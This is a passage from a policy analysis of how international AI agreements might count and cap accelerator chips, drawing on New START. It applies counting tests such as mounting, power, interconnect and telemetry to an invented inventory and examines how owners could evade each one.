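The word "telemetry" can cause confusion because New START also used it, to mean the measurements a missile sent back during a test flight, such as data on how its stages performed. The United States and Russia exchanged recordings from a limited number of launches to make their missile programmes more transparent. A missile in a silo sent no such data, and the exchange did not affect whether it counted as deployed. That depended on what the silo held, which the two countries tracked through notices, unique identifiers and inspections.

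A report used to count chips has more in common with the notices and identifiers than with flight-test data, because it tells the other party which item is in which state. A chip's temperature and power readings do look like flight-test data, since both are a machine's measurements of its own operation. But flight-test data would be a better model for an agreement about how fast a new chip is.

A New START notice was a government's formal statement, which inspectors could check on site, whereas a chip's report is automatic and shows only that the chip answered. The treaty's notices also recorded changes, so if no notice arrived, the last declared status stood. An equivalent rule for chips would keep a chip that isn't reporting in its last confirmed group until a notice and some check supported a change. Under that rule, a running chip would not count as stored just because it lost its connection,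 and a sealed chip in a warehouse would not have to report.

### Secrecy, trust and older chips

Governments may refuse to let chips at military or intelligence sites report their location, and regular power readings could also show when a site was busy. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for secure processors that monitor AI chips, describes a partial solution. A device could time its own messages to a landmark without identifying itself, then confirm that it was in a permitted area without revealing its exact location. The device would still need an outside connection, and some identifier to prevent it from being counted twice.

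The most sensitive sites might reject even that connection. They would then need inspectors, which could be harder to accept. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) singles out on-site inspections as likely to raise objections about privacy and sovereignty.

Trust in the manufacturer is a harder problem. NVIDIA designs the chip, issues its certificates and decides whether its measurements pass. A US customer may find that acceptable, but China would be relying on an American company's word about both countries' chips. Publishing the monitoring program's code lets others inspect that program, but not the chip that produces the signature.

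Baker and colleagues regard untrusted suppliers as a severe problem for security features inside chips and say that insecure chips may need replacing. One alternative is monitoring devices that both parties have examined and that sit outside the chips. Some versions could be added to existing servers, but many do not exist yet.

Alpay and Alpay try to avoid relying on the manufacturer's certificates by identifying a chip from tiny differences in how long its parts take to reach memory. In their test, the method correctly distinguished an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000, which are different products. A treaty register needs to distinguish thousands of chips of the same model, and for that Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier work by others.

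Fleet Intelligence covers only NVIDIA's data-centre chips. The Chip Security Act would also apply to AMD and other US suppliers, but an American export law cannot require a Chinese manufacturer to add reporting to chips it sells in China. An agreement could require every maker to support a common signed report. Until all of them did, the telemetry test would exclude some chips because of who made them, even if the chips were in heavy use.

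Older chips create a similar gap, because Fleet Intelligence can monitor the H100 and H200 but supports attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The CAIS Action Fund, a group campaigning for location checks, says that working prototypes already exist on H100s and that a software update would be enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says the H100 appears to have protection against reinstalling old firmware, but that the current version is probably not secure enough, so new chips might be needed.

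Both positions are reasonable because they concern different opponents. A software update may be enough to catch a reseller who diverts a few racks, but a government with physical control of 100,000 chips has much more time and expertise to defeat it.

### The telemetry test against the four criteria

Remote reporting has an advantage over mounting as a measure of usable computing, because a chip must have power and working software to report. The test therefore correctly excludes racks without power. But it can miss chips in full use on an isolated network, and it counts idle and busy chips equally.

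Once the system exists, a computer can easily check reports at a scale that would be impossible for a team of inspectors. If a million chips each sent one signed report a day, the computer would handle about 12 a second. Signed replies can also expose fake equipment. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment alleging that smugglers placed non-working replicas of servers, with copied serial-number labels, where inspectors would see them. A replica could pass a visual count but could not produce a genuine chip's signature. These checks depend on both parties trusting the signatures.

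The telemetry test's greatest weakness is how easily an owner can change the count. An owner who turns off a rack to defeat the power test cannot use it until it is turned back on. But a chip can keep working after it stops reporting, so an owner who benefits from the missing reports loses nothing.

The test also needs a rule for missing reports to give every chip exactly one status. The rule must specify how often a chip has to report, how long a gap is allowed, and what status the chip gets after a longer gap. It must also cover chips that have never reported, since a new rack might be waiting for power or already running without sending reports.

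As with the fabric test, a one-way rule would work better. A chip would count as installed from its first signed reply from a declared site until inspectors confirmed its removal. Owners could still delay that first reply, so the agreement would need another starting point for racks already in a hall, such as a deadline after delivery.

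## One inventory counted under each test

This invented example shows how much the count can depend on the test. One owner has 12,960 equally fast accelerators, 720 of them loose modules in boxes and the rest in 170 racks of 72. The mix is not meant to be typical, but parts of it have real counterparts. For example, 20 of the racks are in a warehouse, much as Amazon was holding racks because some of its sites lacked power, according to IBTimes UK.

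| Group | Chips | Mounted anywhere | Mounted in a data hall | Drawing power | In an interconnect domain | On the cluster network | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxed modules | 720 | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| 20 complete racks in a warehouse | 1,440 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| 10 racks in the hall without power | 720 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| 10 racks switched off for repair | 720 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
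| 10 powered racks without switch trays | 720 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| 20 powered racks with no network between them | 1,440 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 10 running racks in an isolated hall | 720 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 90 running racks that report | 6,480 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Total** | **12,960** | **12,240** | **10,800** | **9,360** | **8,640** | **7,200** | **6,480** |

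The following details are also assumptions. The racks under repair are still connected to their supply, so the connection variant of the power test would count 10,080 chips. The racks without switch trays have no cables to other racks and send no reports. The isolated hall has its own cluster network with no outside link.

The inventory leaves out the 36 general-purpose processors in each rack, 6,120 in all. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise limit their analysis to AI accelerators and leave open whether other processors could be used to violate an agreement.

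### A cap of 9,000

Suppose an agreement allows this owner 9,000 installed chips, which is exactly 125 racks.

| Test | Count | Against the cap | Racks that drop out at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mounted anywhere | 12,240 | 3,240 over | None (only the boxed modules are missing) |
| Mounted in a data hall | 10,800 | 1,800 over | 20 in the warehouse |
| Drawing power | 9,360 | 360 over | 10 without power, 10 under repair |
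| In an interconnect domain | 8,640 | 360 under | 10 without switch trays |
| On the cluster network | 7,200 | 1,800 under | 20 with no network between them |
| Reporting | 6,480 | 2,520 under | 10 in the isolated hall |

The same equipment breaks the cap under three tests and satisfies it under the other three. The highest count is almost twice the lowest.

On the day of the count, 9,360 chips can do useful work, including 720 in racks without switch trays, though those 720 can only work separately. The owner is running more than 9,000 chips, but the last three tests don't show this. Under the reporting test, the owner could start another 35 racks and still declare itself within the limit.

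The power test gives the right answer here by only five racks, so what the owner does on the morning of the inspection could easily change the result.

### What can change in an hour, a week or a few months

The times in this example are assumptions unless a source is named. They are meant for an owner that has its own staff on site and wants to move quickly.

**Within an hour**, the owner can switch racks off and on, create or delete partitions, and start or stop reports, all without anyone entering the hall. NVIDIA's *Manual Addition of GB200/GB300 Rack Entries* gives the commands that put a compute tray's power under the control of its management controller, which an administrator can reach over the network. In June 2026 CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, described a controller at the top of each of its Vera Rubin racks that operates the power functions and coolant valves by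 software. Neither source times a shutdown of many racks, so the hour is a guess, and the work probably takes less time.

Under the power test, this owner can comply within an hour by switching off five of the ten racks without switch trays, which are its least useful running machines. Its count then falls to exactly 9,000. It can switch the five racks on again once the inspectors have left.

The domain count would also change whenever scheduling software split a rack for a new job, unless the rule counted whole domains regardless of partitions.

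**A week.** Several kinds of physical work fit into this period:

- The crew connects the ten unpowered racks. They need up to 1.4 megawatts, which the hall is assumed to have spare.
- The crew fits 90 switch trays, nine for each rack that lacks them, from stock on site.
- Technicians run the missing network cables. Forty racks with 72 ports each need 2,880 cables, and at five minutes a cable that is 240 hours of work, or five days for six people.
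- The ten racks under repair return to service.

There is some evidence that a week is realistic for a complete rack in a prepared hall. PC Gamer's *Racks packing Nvidia's newest and shiniest AI supercomputer Blackwell Ultra cards* reported that CoreWeave had deployed GB300 racks that Dell delivered the week before. Dell had built and tested them beforehand to minimize work on site. This was a showcase delivery by two companies with an interest in speed, so an ordinary one may take longer.

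**A few months.** The warehouse racks need up to 2.8 megawatts that the owner doesn't yet have, and the boxed modules need 90 eight-chip servers. Both could take much more or much less than a few months. If the power were available, the racks might be working within weeks. NVIDIA (2024) said that training at Colossus began 19 days after the first rack rolled onto the floor, but did not say how many racks were running by then. *Three Weeks in Batam*, from the engineer rikkisnah's blog, is weaker evidence for the same timescale. It describes a three-week trip to Indonesia in March 2025 to help get a GB200 system working. But if the owner has to wait for a new grid connection, Singh notes that securing the supply can take years.

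| Test | Today | After a week of work | After a few months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mounted anywhere | 12,240 | 12,240 | 12,960 |
| Mounted in a data hall | 10,800 | 10,800 | 12,960 |
| Drawing power | 9,360 | 10,800 | 12,960 |
| In an interconnect domain | 8,640 | 10,800 | 12,960 |
| On the cluster network | 7,200 | 10,800 | 12,960 |
| Reporting | 6,480 | 10,800 | 12,960 |

The last column treats the 90 new servers as one or more separate domains, and the last row assumes that the owner lets every chip report. Within a week, the four lower counts can all rise to 10,800, which the data-hall variant of the mounting test gives on the first day. That variant overstates what the owner can run today by 1,440 chips, but it is a good estimate of what the owner could run next week, which is arguably what matters for an agreement concerned with breakout.

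This result depends on the spare 1.4 megawatts. Without it, the ten unpowered racks stay off, and the power count after a week is 10,080. A hall with hundreds of racks and no power would produce a much larger error.

### The New START pattern applied

New START combined a physical condition for deployed status, a short list of exclusions, notice of each change, and a second limit on a wider total. A version for chips could count a chip as installed when it is fixed in a server, unless the server is at a declared factory, a declared repair site or a sealed warehouse. The owner would report every change within five days. The agreement would cap installed chips at 9,000 and all chips, installed and stored, at 13,000 (another invented figure).

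| Group | Chips | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxed modules | 720 | Stored | They are not in a server |
| Warehouse racks | 1,440 | Stored | The warehouse is declared and sealed |
| Racks in the hall without power | 720 | Installed | Power is not part of the definition |
| Racks switched off for repair | 720 | Installed | The hall is not a declared repair site |
| Racks without switch trays | 720 | Installed | The chips are in servers |
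| Racks with no network between them | 1,440 | Installed | Networks are not part of the definition |
| Racks in the isolated hall | 720 | Installed | Silence does not change a chip's status |
| Racks that report | 6,480 | Installed | The chips are in servers |

The installed total is 10,800, so the owner is 1,800 over the first limit. Its 12,960 chips are just within the second.

The racks under repair still count even though nobody can use them, which may seem harsh. New START had similar rules. A bomber under maintenance left the deployed count only when it was at a separate repair facility, and a silo left only once its missile had been removed. The owner of the chips could likewise take the ten racks out of the count by sending them to a repair building, or by removing the boards and storing them. Switching the racks off in place would not be enough, because they could be switched back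 on immediately.

The accelerators in the warehouse are excluded from the installed total only if the owner declares the warehouse and lets inspectors seal it. Otherwise, the total rises to 12,240.

To comply, the owner has to move 25 racks out of the hall. The obvious choice is the ten without power, the ten under repair and five of the racks that lack switch trays. That would leave 9,000 chips installed and 3,960 stored, and the owner would lose the use of only 360 working chips. The move takes perhaps a week, and inspectors can observe it.

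For this to work, the second limit has to cover installed and stored chips together. New START's limit of 800 systems included the 700 deployed ones, as the Congressional Research Service explains. If the chip agreement had instead capped stored chips separately at 3,000, moving 25 racks into storage would have brought the owner under the installed limit but put it 960 over the storage limit. Under a total limit of 13,000, changing a chip's status never affects whether the owner is within the total. The drawback is that an owner with fewer chips installed may keep more in storage. An owner with 6,000 installed, for example, could store 7,000.

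The number of notices looks manageable. Restarts, partitions and network faults would not require notices, so the 25 racks would need 25 that week, each listing 72 chips. A large company would send far more. Amazon's cloud business and NVIDIA plan to deploy two million additional accelerators in 2027 and 2028, according to IBTimes UK. That would be about 38 racks a day if all of them came in racks of 72.

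### Joining tests with "and" or "or"

An agreement could also combine tests. In this inventory, any chip that passes a later test also passes all the earlier ones, so joining two tests with "and" gives the lower of their two counts, and joining them with "or" gives the higher.

| A chip is installed if it is… | Count | What takes it out of the count |
|---|---|---|
| in a data hall **and** drawing power | 9,360 | Switching it off, or moving it |
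| in a data hall **and** in an interconnect domain | 8,640 | Removing a switch tray, or any of the above |
| mounted, powered, networked **and** reporting | 6,480 | Blocking its report, or any of the above |
| in a data hall **or** drawing power anywhere | 10,800 | Moving it out and keeping it off |
| mounted anywhere **or** passing any other test | 12,240 | Taking it out of its server and keeping it off |

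In real equipment, the chips that pass a stricter test don't always all pass a looser one. If the ten racks without switch trays had network cables and sent reports, 7,200 chips would be reporting and 8,640 would be in a domain, but 720 of the reporting chips would not be in a domain. Requiring both would give a count of 6,480, while accepting either would give 9,360, which is the number of chips at work.

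The more important difference is in how owners can respond. Under an "and" rule, a chip leaves the count as soon as it fails one test, so an owner will choose whichever test is easiest to fail. Adding telemetry to a mounting test with "and" makes the combination as easy to evade as telemetry alone. Requiring more proof before a chip counts as installed benefits the owner, even though it can make the rule look strict.

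Under an "or" rule, a chip has to fail every test to count as stored. The rule is harder to evade, but it tends to count more chips as installed, and inspectors have more to check before they accept that a chip is in storage. Most of the other tests also add few chips to those counted by the test of mounting in a data hall, since nearly every chip that is powered, networked or reporting is already in one.

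Power is an exception. If the owner brings mobile generators and cooling to its warehouse and starts the 20 racks there, the data-hall variant still gives 10,800, while "in a data hall or drawing power anywhere" gives the correct 12,240. The broader rule would need to exclude power drawn during testing at declared factories, or every rack would count as installed before delivery.

The rules could also set different tests for when a chip becomes installed and when it becomes stored. A chip could become installed as soon as it is in a data hall or draws power anywhere outside a declared factory. It would become stored only once it is out of the hall and switched off, and inspectors have sealed its location. This gives a count of 10,800 for the invented inventory, the same as the New START pattern, and closes the gap that the generators would open.

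### Parking chips short of the line

A critic could object that wherever the agreement draws the line, owners will keep equipment one step short of it, and they will choose the step that is quickest to complete. If a chip must be in a data hall to count, owners will leave racks at the loading dock. If it must draw power, they will leave the breakers off. If it must be in a domain, they will keep one switch tray per rack on a shelf. Even the 25 racks that the owner moved out to comply are parked, and they could be back in about a week.

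The objection is right about the incentive, but parking costs the owner much more under some tests than others. A rack at the dock or with its breakers off does no work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that shutting AI chips down completely could be very costly, because they may be creating economic value or supporting critical services. An owner with customers waiting would bear that cost every day. Under the fabric and telemetry tests, the owner can park chips that keep working. It could take the switch trays out of the 120 powered racks that have them, which would bring its domain count to zero, and still run 9,360 chips separately. It could also block every telemetry report without losing anything.

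A stricter physical test makes parking slower. If a chip counts whenever it is mounted in a server, wherever that server is, the owner would have to remove 3,240 chips from their servers to get under 9,000. At two chips a board and half an hour a board, that would take 810 hours, or about ten working days for ten people. Putting them back would take just as long. The owner could avoid this delay with future chips by buying them as loose boards and never mounting them.

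The better reply is to cap the total number of chips an owner can hold, installed or not. If only installed chips were capped, this owner could buy another 9,000, keep them in finished racks and double its computing power whenever it had enough electricity. With a cap of 13,000 on the total, it could add at most 4,000 to its 9,000, or 44%, however it arranged them. The cap on the total also limits hidden use, because an owner that stopped its chips from reporting under the telemetry test could run at most 13,000.

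According to Scher and colleagues, large-scale training can be prevented by ensuring either that nobody has the hardware or that nobody uses it for that purpose. A cap on the total is a mild form of the first approach. A tighter cap makes the choice of test matter less, and if the cap were also 9,000, the choice would not matter.

But a tight total leaves owners little room for spares. At New START's ratio of 800 to 700, the owner could hold about 10,290 chips, which leaves a reserve of only 1,290 when all 9,000 are installed. Its boxed modules and the racks under repair already come to 1,440, before any new deliveries are stored. The parties would have to decide how much breakout to accept so that owners could keep ordinary spares, because the counting rules don't settle that question.

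The reply also fails if equipment can leave the total too easily. New START stopped counting launchers and bombers that their owner had converted to other uses, and some of those conversions were easy to reverse. il Giornale's *Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico* reported in February 2026, after the treaty had expired, that the US Air Force was ready to restore nuclear weapons to all of its 76 B-52 bombers if ordered, including 30 that had been limited to conventional weapons. The article describes the work as fairly modest, involving wiring, connection boxes and switches for the nuclear codes. It adds that the Navy could reopen four missile tubes on each of its 14 Ohio-class submarines. The United States could therefore own 86 launchers and bombers that didn't count toward the treaty's limit of 800, a number equal to more than a tenth of that limit.

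For chips, the equivalent would be a firmware change that the owner says makes them useless for AI. If the total then excluded those chips, one software update might make them usable for AI again. An agreement could avoid this by removing chips from the total only after inspectors confirm their destruction, as the draft by Scher and colleagues would do.

If the cap applied to each company separately, the hypothetical owner could also lower its total by 1,440 chips without moving any of them, by leaving its 20 warehouse racks in the manufacturer's name until it had power for them. To prevent this, the cap would have to cover all chips in a country, or all chips under its companies' control, including stock that no customer had yet paid for.
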